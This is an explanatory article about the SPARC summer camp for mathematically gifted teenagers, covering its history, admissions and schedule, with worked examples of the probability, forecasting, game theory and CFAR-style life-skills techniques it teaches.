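# What SPARC teaches: mathematics, probability and applied rationality at a summer camp for teenagers

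## What SPARC is and how a camp day works

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, or SPARC, is a free residential camp in California for about 30 high school students, most of them very good at mathematics. It first met in August 2012 and, according to its organizers, has run every year since. The camp lasts between ten days and two weeks. Students take classes on probability, programming and other technical subjects, as well as classes on habits, decisions and dealing with people. They spend much of the day outside class.

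Applied rationality means using findings from probability, decision theory and psychology to form more accurate beliefs and reach one's goals. The word "applied" matters because a student may be able to prove Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim, without ever thinking to use it outside a mathematics exam. SPARC's *Student life* page, which describes the camp's program, introduces a class on forecasting by saying that Bayes' rule "isn't just a probability theorem".

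### Founders and the Center for Applied Rationality

*Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018), an interview with the camp's director, Yan Zhang, names Zhang, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch and Anna Salamon as founders. Several of them had been the kind of teenager the camp looks for. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch described Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang as alumni of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship in mathematics for high school students. He listed Christiano, Steinhardt and the Center for Applied Rationality as the camp's organizers, and himself and Zhang among the instructors.

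For years the founders ran SPARC in their spare time. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality*, which explains the grantmaker's 2016 grant to the camp, describes their roles. Christiano was program manager while working on a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. Steinhardt, a graduate student in artificial intelligence at Stanford, led corporate fundraising. Zhang held a visiting post in mathematics at Berkeley, and Critch was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Salamon headed the Center for Applied Rationality and was the only one of the five paid for work on SPARC. The camp had no full-time staff. Zhang still directs it and now teaches mathematics at San Jose State University, according to the camp's 2026 appeal on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations.

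The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, mainly to adults. By its own count, it ran about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, each lasting four and a half days, and it began inviting people to new ones in 2025. CFAR helped run SPARC and supplied some of its first course material. It was also the camp's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received and held the camp's money because SPARC was not a legal entity. Open Philanthropy was still routing a SPARC grant through CFAR in 2022, but SPARC has since registered as a separate nonprofit.

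Many of the people around both organizations are also interested in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. SPARC instructors teach its core ideas. Zhang told Davey that they have many conversations about it, "but we don't push the students to become EA".

### Who gets in

Critch wrote before the 2013 camp that it was for students with top national rankings in mathematics contests. In 2016, Open Philanthropy still described the typical student as exceptionally good at mathematics, often with a high score in a national or international competition. Zhang and his colleagues later tried also admitting a few excellent writers and original thinkers. He said this consistently worked well because those students "bring something that the Math Olympiad kids don't have".

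SPARC has few formal requirements for such a selective program. According to Borderless' *SPARC*, a listing for prospective applicants, the 2026 camp was open to anyone in the world who was in high school or had not yet finished a first year of university, though SPARC generally takes students in 11th grade or above. The camp asked for no grades, test scores or recommendation letters. Applicants answered SPARC's own questions in writing, described projects or awards they were proud of, and in some cases had a short interview. The camp still attracts contest winners. The Manifund appeal mentions that three students in the group from the year it was written, about a tenth of the camp, had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also says that students are interested in consciousness, policy and the inner workings of AI models.

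Families pay nothing for tuition, food or lodging, and *SPARC applications are now live*, a post by a former student, mentions help with travel costs for those who need it. Donors and sponsors cover the cost of a camp, which the organizers put at $100,000 to $150,000. The upper figure comes to about $450 per student per day.

### How long it lasts and how much of it is class

Christiano's short, undated slides, *SPARC*, describe a 12-day camp for 30 students, with 30 hours of class plus labs, other activities and "lots of discussion". The figures are probably for the summer 2016 camp, because Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists a talk on education by Salamon and Christiano for 5 January 2017, with the slides attached. This is slightly uncertain, because the slides list Christiano's affiliation as Berkeley, while the conference program lists it as OpenAI. He may have reused an older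 set.

Thirty hours of class over 12 days averages two and a half hours a day. If two of those days were rest days, as in the camp's more recent schedule, students had three hours of class on each of the other ten. That would match the recent schedule's three morning seminars if each lasted an hour, though the match may be a coincidence because the two descriptions come from different years. In either case, formal teaching took up less than a fifth of a student's waking time.

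The camp has changed length more than once. Going by the dates in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the first one ran for eight days at Berkeley, from August 6 to 13, 2012. From 2013 to 2016 it spanned 13 calendar days each summer, and by 2019 it was down to ten. In 2026 SPARC met for 11 calendar days, from July 22 to August 1, at California State University, East Bay, where it had also met in 2024. The Manifund appeal gives the length as ten days in one passage and about 11 in another, for roughly 30 students. The group has stayed the same size, but the camp is a couple of days shorter than it was from 2013 to 2016, although outside listings still call it a two-week program.

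SPARC teaches on fewer days than the camp lasts. In 2017, students arrived on the first evening and left on the last morning. If the 2026 camp followed that pattern, it had nine full days, including two rest days, which left seven days with seminars, or about 21 hours of morning class.

### A day in order

Days at SPARC vary, but the camp publishes an average schedule. Breakfast is followed by "morning meta", which, judging by its name, is a meeting about the camp itself. Students then have three seminars, at 9, 10 and 11 a.m. After lunch, they have electives from 1 p.m. and activities from 3 p.m., then free time until dinner (the schedule lists free time as starting at 1 p.m., evidently a mistake). The day's program ends with a visiting speaker at 7 p.m.

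Classes have six to eight students, so a camp of 30 splits into four or five groups. If every group has a seminar in every morning slot, the staff must teach 12 to 15 sessions before lunch, which takes a lot of instructors. SPARC's European offshoot, which began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, planned on ten instructors for roughly 20 students, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*. At the same ratio SPARC would need 15, though its ratio may have been different.

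Most classes are discussions, but some are lectures and others consist mainly of exercises done in class. The small groups matter most for the discussions, because with seven people and an hour, everyone can talk for several minutes, which a lecture to all 30 would not allow. Christiano's slides list the subjects under three headings: "math and computer science", "decision-making and being a human" and "the world outside". A student could have classes in all three in one morning.

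The afternoon is less structured, and students choose which elective classes to take. Activities range from technical to purely social and include programming in pairs, improvised theater, a negotiation workshop, and a "Fermithon", in which students compete at making rough numerical estimates. In their free time, many students play board games, either abstract strategy games or games for larger groups in which players try to work out who is lying.

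Evening speakers have included academics, company heads and philanthropists, and students can often talk with them in person. Davey's interview mentions guests from OpenAI, Dropbox, Quora and Open Philanthropy. Albert Ni, the Dropbox engineer, talked about the mistakes that mathematically minded people tend to make later in life. More recent guests have come from Anthropic, Stripe and the trading firm Citadel.

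There are no seminars on the two rest days. Staff and students organize their own activities and outings, and each student decides how to spend the day.

### Projects the students run

The organizers encourage students to start their own projects, during the camp and after it. One group built a zip line that carried food between two buildings. Another obtained the materials for and folded what the organizers call the largest origami dragon in the world. A third wrote software for a real-life version of Hunters versus Speedrunners, a popular variant of the video game *Minecraft*.

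None of these teaches much mathematics. In the Manifund appeal, the organizers explain them in terms of "agency", their term for a student's sense of being able to go beyond the confines of high school or college classes. They expect someone who has completed an unusual project at 17 to have the confidence to try a larger one later. The money they sought in 2026 was for such projects, including ones that begin after camp. SPARC had earlier supported students who ran mathematics competitions at their colleges or organized retreats for programmers and writers, and had helped international and lower-income alumni apply to American universities.

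### Why the staff leave so much time free

Zhang starts by asking which one additional piece of knowledge would help a given student most, which he calls thinking on the margin. He told Davey that for someone who has already won olympiads, the answer is usually not more mathematics. He named social skills and productive argument as common weak points, and both are hard to practice during a lecture. The founders also considered what had been memorable about their own schooling and tried to provide more of it.

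In 2017 they went further and made half of all classes optional, an idea from Ofer Grossman, a former student who had joined the staff. The classes stayed full, which Davey attributes to the students' appreciation of the culture. The founders had also come to think that conversations after class often did more for students than the classes, so they scheduled one-on-one meetings and group discussions. In the camp's early years, an organizer answering questions online had already said that most of SPARC's value would always come from informal discussion, and that the amount of time not spent teaching was among the best things about the camp.

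These are the staff's own judgments, and the 2017 experiment supports them less than it may seem to. Full rooms are good evidence that students wanted the classes, but they don't show that talk outside class is worth more and, if anything, suggest the opposite. It is also unclear what alternative students had, since a student who skips an optional class while most of the camp attends it has few people left to talk to.

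Some former students agree with the staff. *SPARC applications are now live* describes a former student's surprise at how much it mattered to meet people of the same age who took seriously the ideas the student had read about online for years. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a teenager, attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a junior counselor in 2015. *Things SPARC* lists "peer group and culture" among the things the camp gave him. He thinks people underrate it, because reflecting on how one lives is very hard to do alone and the camp supplied people to compare notes with. He may be biased, since he liked the camp enough to return twice.

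### Where the information comes from

Most public information about SPARC comes from people with a stake in it. The camp publishes sample classes and a description of an average day, but not a syllabus. Its organizers have given some further details in interviews, slides and online threads. Funders have explained their grants, sometimes with the camp's help. SPARC staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's 2016 text before it was published, but it gives the camp's age as three years, although four summers had passed. A few participants have also written about their time there. Chen's account, which describes the camp as he knew it between 2013 and 2015, is the most detailed. In March 2018 he added a warning that it now seemed "significantly less accurate" to him, because his views had changed and SPARC had changed direction substantially since 2015.

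## Probability, estimation, game theory and programming

SPARC's students arrive already good at mathematics, so much of its technical teaching applies mathematics to new subjects. Christiano described the aim in his slides as "thinking rigorously about a much broader range of topics". Critch's first listed teaching objective for the 2013 camp was to give students mathematical tools for judging large decisions, such as whether a public policy works or how efficient a charity is. The camp describes each sample class in only a sentence or two, so the worked examples that follow are illustrations, not SPARC handouts.

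### Bayes' rule

Chen remembers technical classes on Bayes' theorem, another name for Bayes' rule, and he counts applying it to real life among the things he learned. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after one has seen some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, meaning the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how likely it is overall. The same rule is easier to use in one's head when written with odds:

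odds after = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favors the hypothesis.

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 9% of those who don't. The odds that a random person has the disease are 1:99, and a positive result is ten times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one. A positive test therefore moves the odds to 10:99, or a probability of about 9%. Many people guess closer to 90% because they forget how rare the disease is. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people, 10 are sick and 9 of them test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So about 9 of the 98 people who test positive are sick.

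A second positive test would multiply the odds by ten again, to 100:99, or a probability of about 50%. This holds only if the two tests err independently. If something harmless in a patient's blood triggers a positive result every time, repeating the test adds almost nothing, just as a second newspaper report adds little if it was copied from the first.

The Bayes class at the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), the SPARC offshoot that began as EuroSPARC, uses the disease example. According to ESPR's program page, the class briefly covers the theory and then asks how much a person can learn from a test result about whether they have the disease. SPARC may well use the same example, since it is a standard one. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* found that medical students solved such problems faster and more accurately with counts of people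 and tree diagrams. Students who can already prove the theorem may need the counts less, but they could still fail to notice when to use it.

### Calibration and the Brier score

SPARC teaches calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, in a class called "Superforecasting". The name comes from research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that a few ordinary volunteers were unusually good at predicting world events. SPARC tells students they will learn to calibrate their confidence and to make more accurate predictions, which are separate skills. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

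The Brier score measures both skills together. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Saying 70% gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who knows nothing about the events and always says 50% also scores 0.25, so the overconfident forecaster does no better in this case.

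In general, if an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the average Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can change the first term only by learning more about the event. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score therefore gives people no reason to exaggerate or understate their confidence.

Chen says SPARC taught him to tell the difference between being 90% and 70% confident that something will happen. This skill is hard to verify from a few predictions. Someone whose "90%" predictions come true 70% of the time in the long run will still get at least nine right in about 15% of batches of ten. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments. Few world events resolve during a ten-day camp, so students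 who want that much feedback would have to rely mostly on quiz questions or predictions about camp life.

### Experiments on forecasting training

The best-known evidence that a short class can improve forecasts comes from a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over a control group. For a forecaster with a score of 0.25, that improvement is roughly half what the overconfident forecaster above would gain by saying 70% instead of 90%.

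The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, then asked them questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. In the first year, 119 people with probability training competed against 152 without it. The training covered updating on new evidence, averaging independent estimates and avoiding common biases. It also taught people to start with a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in them. Using comparison classes was the habit most clearly associated with accuracy. Jacob Steinhardt, one of SPARC's founders, also covers it in a separate forecasting course. In *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes*, he tells students that they will often have very little data and must rely on loosely similar cases and their own knowledge of the world.

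A newer analysis of the same tournament, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found that the 214 forecasters with training and the 199 without it were almost equally accurate, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. It included only people who were new to the tournament in its second, third or fourth season. Training did lead people to write more when explaining their forecasts, cite more facts and use more statistical reasoning. The two samples differ considerably, because Chang and colleagues included returning forecasters and counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Chang and colleagues found no significant sign that people who practiced more gained more from training, although it might still help mainly those who keep forecasting.

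Training had a larger effect in a later US government tournament. According to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), one team randomly assigned participants either to about 30 minutes of training or to reading popular articles about forecasting. The trained group was more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations. Animated lessons worked better than static ones.

Studies of calibration alone also have mixed results. In the first tournament, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* found overconfidence of only 3%, which training and teamwork together cut to 1%. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no improvement in two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, that gave people scores and feedback on their confidence.

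Some of the apparent successes may also come from people learning to sound less sure. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The analysts had been giving ranges that were too narrow, and the course helped. On true-or-false questions, they started out underconfident and became more so. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a similar pattern. Its 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells, and their calibration improved only if they had practiced with an AI that gave cautious probabilities. That group's judgments became less extreme, but there was little sign that it had become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. Lowering everyone's confidence might still help a group of overconfident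 teenagers, but it is a cruder skill than the one Chen describes.

All of this is weak evidence about SPARC. In the last two years of the first tournament, participants averaged 41 years of age and two thirds had some graduate education. They had volunteered to forecast world politics for months, and they could see their scores and rankings throughout. SPARC students get a discussion class and then a few more days of camp. They may learn faster than the adults did, or gain less because they already know the probability theory. Forecasting contests for teenagers haven't shown which is true. Alliance for Decision Education's *Can Forecasting Competitions Advance Decision Education?* (2022) describes a pilot with more than 80 students in three schools, and the organization's *Forecasting the Future 2024* (2025) reports that 480 students registered for a six-week tournament, but these numbers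 measure interest rather than improvement.

### Causal inference

Causal inference is the study of how changing one thing would affect another. Two things can usually occur together even if changing one would not affect the other. Manifund's page for the 2026 camp lists causal inference among the skills SPARC emphasizes, and SPARC's homepage for the 2024 camp lists it as "causal modeling" among the camp's university-level topics.

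In the forecasting studies, for example, if people chose for themselves whether to take the training, the keenest might sign up, and they might have forecast better even without it. Keenness would then be a confounder, a common cause of training and accuracy. A causal model represents this as a diagram with one arrow from keenness to training and another from keenness to accuracy. Random assignment removes the first arrow, because a coin flip doesn't depend on how keen anyone is.

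Other studies have weaker designs. Kelly and Mandel had no untrained group, so some of the change they saw could have come from taking a similar test twice. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) found modest gains among 153 business students who forecast college football games. Its analysis matched similar participants, which can account only for differences the researchers recorded.

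However, adjusting for more variables can sometimes mislead. A camp might admit anyone who is excellent at either mathematics or writing. Even if the two talents were unrelated among teenagers in general, the weaker mathematicians at the camp would tend to be the better writers, because they had to get in on their writing. Someone who studied only the campers could wrongly conclude that mathematics harms writing.

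### Fermi estimates

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation of an unknown quantity from simpler quantities that one can guess. SPARC students practice this kind of arithmetic in the Fermithon and in "Statistical street fighting", a class that uses basic arithmetic to train what SPARC calls a student's "BS-detector". ESPR's class of the same name is about how people mislead with statistics without saying anything false, though its content may differ from SPARC's.

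One can estimate the number of high school teachers in the United States from its population of about 340 million. If people live for about 80 years and are spread evenly across ages, there are 4.25 million people of each age. High school lasts four years, which gives 17 million students. With 25 students to a class, schools need 680,000 teachers in classrooms at any moment. If each teacher teaches five periods out of six, the total rises to about 820,000.

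The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the figure at a little over one million, so the estimate is roughly a fifth too low. The official count implies about 16 students per teacher, while the estimate used about 21, so real classes are probably smaller than 25 or teachers have more time outside them. The estimate is still good enough to reject a claim that five million high school teachers quit last year.

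*Introduction to Fermi estimates* (Sempere, 2022) is a set of notes from a class given at ESPR before its own Fermithon. It explains that estimating several steps and multiplying the results can give a better answer than guessing the total directly. One reason is that errors partly cancel. If three guesses are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2, compared with 3.4 if all three errors went in the same direction. The method loses this advantage when one mistaken belief affects every step.

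According to the Manifund appeal, the Fermithon is meant to improve students' calibration. The contest presumably asks for ranges, since a single best guess doesn't show how confident a student is. SPARC's scoring rules are not public, but a similar contest, described in the slides *Estimathon!*, divides the top of each correct range by the bottom and rounds up, and the lowest score wins. A range of 500,000 to 1.5 million teachers would score 3. A narrower range would score better if it still contained the answer, so contestants have to judge how much they know. Practice with ranges may not improve calibration on other kinds of questions, since Kelly and Mandel found that the analysts' improvement on ranges was uncorrelated with their improvement on true-or-false questions.

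### Game theory

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. Chen writes that SPARC taught him to recognize real situations as well-understood games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. ESPR also teaches game theory, according to its *FAQ*.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each can stay silent or confess, and the table shows how many years each would spend in prison.

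| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 10, B: 0 |
| A confesses | A: 0, B: 10 | A: 5, B: 5 |

A serves less time by confessing, whether B stays silent (0 years instead of 1) or confesses (5 years instead of 10). The same is true for B, so both confess and serve five years, although each would serve only one if both stayed silent. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice.

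In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. The first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Each driver's best choice now depends on the other's, and there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. So knowing that a situation is an equilibrium doesn't explain why people ended up in that one rather than another.

Chen's example is that college tuition is expensive "because this is the Nash equilibrium", but he gives no model. High tuition is an equilibrium only if no college could gain by changing its price while the others kept theirs. This looks doubtful among similar colleges with empty places, since a college that cut its price could take students from its rivals.

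The claim is more plausible for very selective colleges. Suppose a college with 1,000 places and 10,000 applicants cut its tuition from $60,000 to $50,000. It would fill the same 1,000 places and lose $10 million a year. But in an equilibrium the college also can't gain by charging more, and this one could probably fill its places at $70,000, since it turns away nine applicants for every student. Something else must keep the price down, such as fear of losing the strongest applicants or a wish to admit students who couldn't pay.

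Chen's argument may work better if it is about spending. When some colleges build better dormitories to attract students, others may have to keep up, and all of them then need higher tuition to pay for it. They might all prefer to spend less, but none wants to cut back first, which is a prisoner's dilemma. This is a reasonable hypothesis about some private colleges, but it fits public colleges less well because state legislatures influence their tuition through budgets and price limits. Chen's one-line version is a useful prompt to ask who would gain by acting differently, but it does not yet explain tuition.

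### Expected value

The expected value (EV) of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Chen uses it to argue for trying new activities, reasoning that the downside is fixed and the benefit could be large, "hence large positive EV".

Suppose a student spends three hours trying a new club. There is a 5% chance that it becomes a lasting interest, which the student values as much as 200 free hours. The expected value is 0.05 × 200 − 3, or a gain of seven hours. At a 1% chance, it would be a loss of one hour. Trying the club is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1.5%, so the decision depends on a small probability, which people find hard to estimate.

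Even a good bet can fail many times in a row. A student who tried 20 such clubs, each with a 5% chance, would spend 60 hours and still have about a 36% chance of finding nothing. The time spent on each club stays at three hours only if the student is willing to quit, and Chen says that he also learned at SPARC to drop classes and activities that weren't adding much to his life. Trying new things and quitting the ones that don't help is easier to justify than trying new things on expected value alone.

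### Programming and algorithms

There is less public information about programming at SPARC than about probability. SPARC mentioned programming labs on its 2024 homepage, and the Manifund appeal mentions pair programming, in which two people usually share one computer, one writing code while the other checks it and thinks ahead. Neither source describes the problems students work on.

Even less is public about algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow. Christiano's slides list "math and computer science" as a subject but don't name any classes. Davey mentions a 2016 or 2017 class called "Optimization", taught by the AI researcher John Schulman, but lists it with classes on machine learning and the future of AI, so it may have covered how to train models rather than algorithms in general.

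The clearest sign of algorithmic thinking is a joke in Chen's list, where he says he learned to buy "O(n) returns for O(1) cost". Computer scientists use this notation to describe how the number of steps a program takes grows with the size of its input, n. Finding a name in an unsorted list takes O(n) steps, because a list twice as long takes about twice as long to search. Reading the first name takes O(1) steps, however long the list is.

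Chen means working once on something that gives a benefit every time one uses it. If a student spends two hours writing a program that saves two minutes a day, the program makes up for that time after 60 days, and after 600 days it has saved 20 hours. The notation leaves out the actual sizes of the effort and the benefit, which matter a great deal in ordinary life. Writing the same program would be a waste of time for a task that the student will do only ten more times.

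## Classes on habits, decisions and dealing with people

SPARC's founders planned the first year's courses by listing things they wished they had known in high school. They also borrowed from CFAR's workshops for adults. An organizer later wrote online that the camp's main themes were statistics, programming and life skills because very quantitative people need all three to apply their talents to a mostly non-quantitative world.

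Chen remembers life skills classes on posture ("literally about having good body posture"), aversion factoring and expanding comfort zones. SPARC also lists noticing and cognitive biases among its sample classes. It has published no steps for any of these, so the procedures below come from CFAR's version for adults. *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) explains them in detail, but its text dates from about 2017, after Chen's time at the camp, according to the online edition, *CFAR Handbook*. SPARC's classes may have differed. CFAR also describes the handbook as reference material for people who have already taken the classes, and compares relying on it alone to reading about how to swing a tennis racket.

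### Aversion factoring

Aversion factoring is a technique for finding out why a person avoids an activity and dealing with each reason separately. Critch developed it for himself before CFAR taught it. Chen gives the example of working out why he isn't exercising and fixing it.

In CFAR's version, a student would first choose an activity that seems worth doing, such as running, and ask what is good about it. If the answer is fitness, another sport might provide it with less discomfort. The student then lists everything unpleasant about running, including reasons that sound silly. Some people never floss because they keep the floss in a drawer. Next, the student draws a diagram of how the goals and aversions are connected, and finally responds to each aversion.

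The first two columns below come from Sabien's own breakdown of running. The responses are illustrations.

| Part of running | Reaction | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Aching shins and knees | Very bad | Swim instead |
| Hot sidewalks | A problem | Run early in the morning |
| Other people watching and judging | Definitely bad | Choose a quiet route, or get used to it |
| Rapid heartbeat and breathing | Unpleasant, but no big deal | Accept it |
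| Feeling fast and light | Excellent | Keep it |

Some aversions are useful. Sore knees may be a sign of injury, so it would be a mistake for a runner to learn to ignore them, but it's probably fine to learn to ignore what strangers think of one's running.

People can easily miss one of their reasons for avoiding something. Critch once decided to climb trees for ten minutes a day, which would give him five hours of exercise a month without a gym fee, but he climbed much less than planned. He suspected that he was afraid of falling, so he asked himself whether he would be completely enthusiastic about climbing if there were crash pads under every tree. The answer was no, because he also disliked meeting people in the cafeteria when his clothes were dirty. He switched to difficult routes close to the ground, practiced falling and bought dark jeans.

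He still climbed less than he expected. During his next session he paid attention to how each moment felt, and realized that he disliked having sap on his hands afterward. The dislike seemed pointless, since he would soon wash his hands anyway. He put his hands in mud for ten minutes, until the unpleasantness fell from three out of ten to two, and did the same with sap the next day. The dislike soon almost disappeared.

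Even Critch, who invented the technique, missed one of his three reasons the first time. People can sincerely give the wrong explanation for their own behavior, so the test of a list is whether the person then does more of the activity. Sabien rates aversion factoring as "anecdotally strong", CFAR's label for classes that instructors have refined using feedback but that have little or no formal research behind them.

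### Expanding comfort zones

Chen learned to climb trees as hands-on practice in a class on comfort zones. Critch, an instructor at the 2013 camp, climbs trees as a hobby, which may explain the choice.

In CFAR's procedure, the participant chooses something they usually feel blocked from doing but might enjoy. Before trying it, they imagine one future in which they still don't do it and another in which they do it freely. If either feels unacceptable, they stop. Otherwise they design and carry out a small, safe experiment, watching their feelings and what happens. Afterward they rest, compare the experience with what they expected, and decide whether to try again.

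In Sabien's example, Alex, who is uneasy about being assertive, goes to a mall and tries to walk straight toward a group of people instead of stepping aside. The first time, she veers off at the last second. She checks that she isn't forcing herself, tries again, and after a few tries finds that people move out of her way. She stops after the sixth attempt, when she is getting tired and a little bored. Alex has learned something about strangers, but it is less clear how much of it applies to disagreeing with a colleague, who will remember the disagreement the next day.

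*Unofficial Canon on Applied Rationality* describes the technique as CFAR's take on exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face something they fear until it frightens them less. One aim was to train people to do things they found unpleasant. CFAR later found that people were pushing themselves into behavior they regretted, and revised the procedure to leave open whether a given fear was worth losing. Chen may have learned the older version. Research has shown that exposure therapy works even for clinical phobias, but not which fears people should try to lose.

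CFAR's adult workshops include an optional evening session in which participants might sing in public or make requests of strangers. Making such exercises optional is probably even more important at a camp for teenagers, who may find it hard to refuse in front of new friends.

### Noticing

SPARC describes noticing as a mindfulness practice for becoming "more in tune with our surroundings". It introduces the class by saying that people ignore 95% of what happens around them. The exact figure is doubtful because nobody can count everything that happens around a person, but people clearly miss a lot.

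CFAR's handbook has no chapter on noticing, so even the adult version of this class is unknown. The closest technique is the "mindful walkthrough", CFAR's name for what Critch did when he discovered the sap. CFAR's workshops also teach Focusing, Eugene Gendlin's method of noticing a vague feeling and trying to find words for it. Both are mainly about a person's own experience, whereas SPARC's description emphasizes what is going on around them.

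Another CFAR exercise, frame-by-frame debugging, shows why noticing might help with habits. The participant recalls a recent failure in detail and looks for the exact moment when it became likely. Suppose a student wants to read before bed but keeps looking at her phone. That moment may be when she puts the phone on her nightstand. If she didn't think of reading then, she needs a reminder, such as a book on her pillow. If she thought of it and preferred the phone, a reminder won't help much, and she could try aversion factoring or ask whether she really wants to read.

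### Putting numbers on small decisions

Chen says SPARC made him "very aggressive at conserving time". He became more willing to spend money to save time and began asking whether he needed to do a task at all. In *CFAR Takeaways*, Critch asks how many minutes a day an annoyance takes up and how many days it will last. He was surprised by how rarely people at CFAR made such calculations. Even those who were good with numbers didn't connect them to their lives.

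An annoyance that wastes four minutes a day, for example, adds up to about 24 hours a year. Paying $50 to get rid of it would save time at about $2 an hour, which many people would accept if they did the calculation. SPARC students can do the calculation, so a class would have to teach them to think of doing it.

### Cognitive biases

SPARC has a class on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. It covers "all the funny things your brain does" and ways to counteract them. Zhang mentioned two biases to Davey, confirmation bias and selection bias.

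Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. In a well-known puzzle, a person tries to find the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sequences and learning whether they fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, but they would also fit if the rule were "any increasing numbers". The person could tell the two rules apart by trying 1, 2, 3.

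Selection bias arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, a report on CFAR's workshops, Keys gives the example of drug treatment programs that report very high success among people who finish. Almost everyone who relapses has dropped out, so the figure is a poor guide to a new patient's chances.

SPARC tells students that they will also learn "how you will never truly overcome" bias. Zhang therefore puts more weight on the camp's culture than on the classes. He told Davey that people at SPARC do a lot of debiasing "in our interactions with each other, very explicitly". This seems sensible, because a friend can often spot a biased argument when the person making it can't. This debiasing works less well if the friends share the bias, which is a risk in a group of 30 people with similar talents and interests.

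### Social skills and negotiation

Zhang would rather teach olympiad winners social skills than more mathematics because, to have an impact, they must also "be able to relate with people". This makes the most sense if impact is the product of the two skills. A student with 9 units of mathematical skill and 2 of social skill would then have an impact of 18. One more unit of mathematical skill would raise it to 20, while one more unit of social skill would raise it to 27.

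However, the value of a class also depends on how much students learn in it. With these numbers, an hour spent on social skills is better only if it produces more than two ninths as many units as an hour of mathematics. That threshold is low, but social skills may be hard to teach in a classroom. Students could also make up for a weakness by working with people who don't share it.

Zhang teaches classes on social skills and signaling. In economics, signaling means doing something that would be hard without a certain quality, in order to show others that you have it when they can't see it for themselves. An employer learns little from a student who says she is hardworking, because anyone could say so, but a program that took her six months to write is more convincing. Zhang may use the word more loosely, for the impressions people make on one another.

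He also sometimes leads improvisation games. SPARC advertises improv to students who want to be funny by saying it will teach them that they already are. Improvisers must respond to what their partner has just said, which leaves no time to prepare a perfect answer. This could be good practice for students used to working on a problem alone until they are sure of the solution.

The negotiation workshop is based on the idea that good negotiations are about cooperation, and SPARC says it teaches strategies for "leaving everyone happy". For example, one of two friends planning a trip might value her choice of destination at 8 points and her choice of dates at 2, while the other values them at 2 and 8. If they meet halfway on both questions, each gets 5 points. If each gives way on the question they care less about, both get 8. This works because their priorities differ, whereas when two people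 are only dividing $100, every extra dollar for one comes from the other.

### What Chen kept

A few months after his last summer at SPARC, Chen estimated that perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used came from the camp, and the rest from mathematics contests and living in college dormitories. He wrote that he had become more reflective and had started to enjoy thinking about how to live well, as he enjoyed hard math problems. He also learned about working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and began using Workflowy, an outlining app, to get his thoughts out of his head.

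He never learned many of the social skills, although he says other students did. He thinks no one can absorb everything SPARC teaches, and that what students learn depends on what matters to them. If he is right, Zhang's reasoning has a practical problem, because the students who most need social skills may be the least interested in them.

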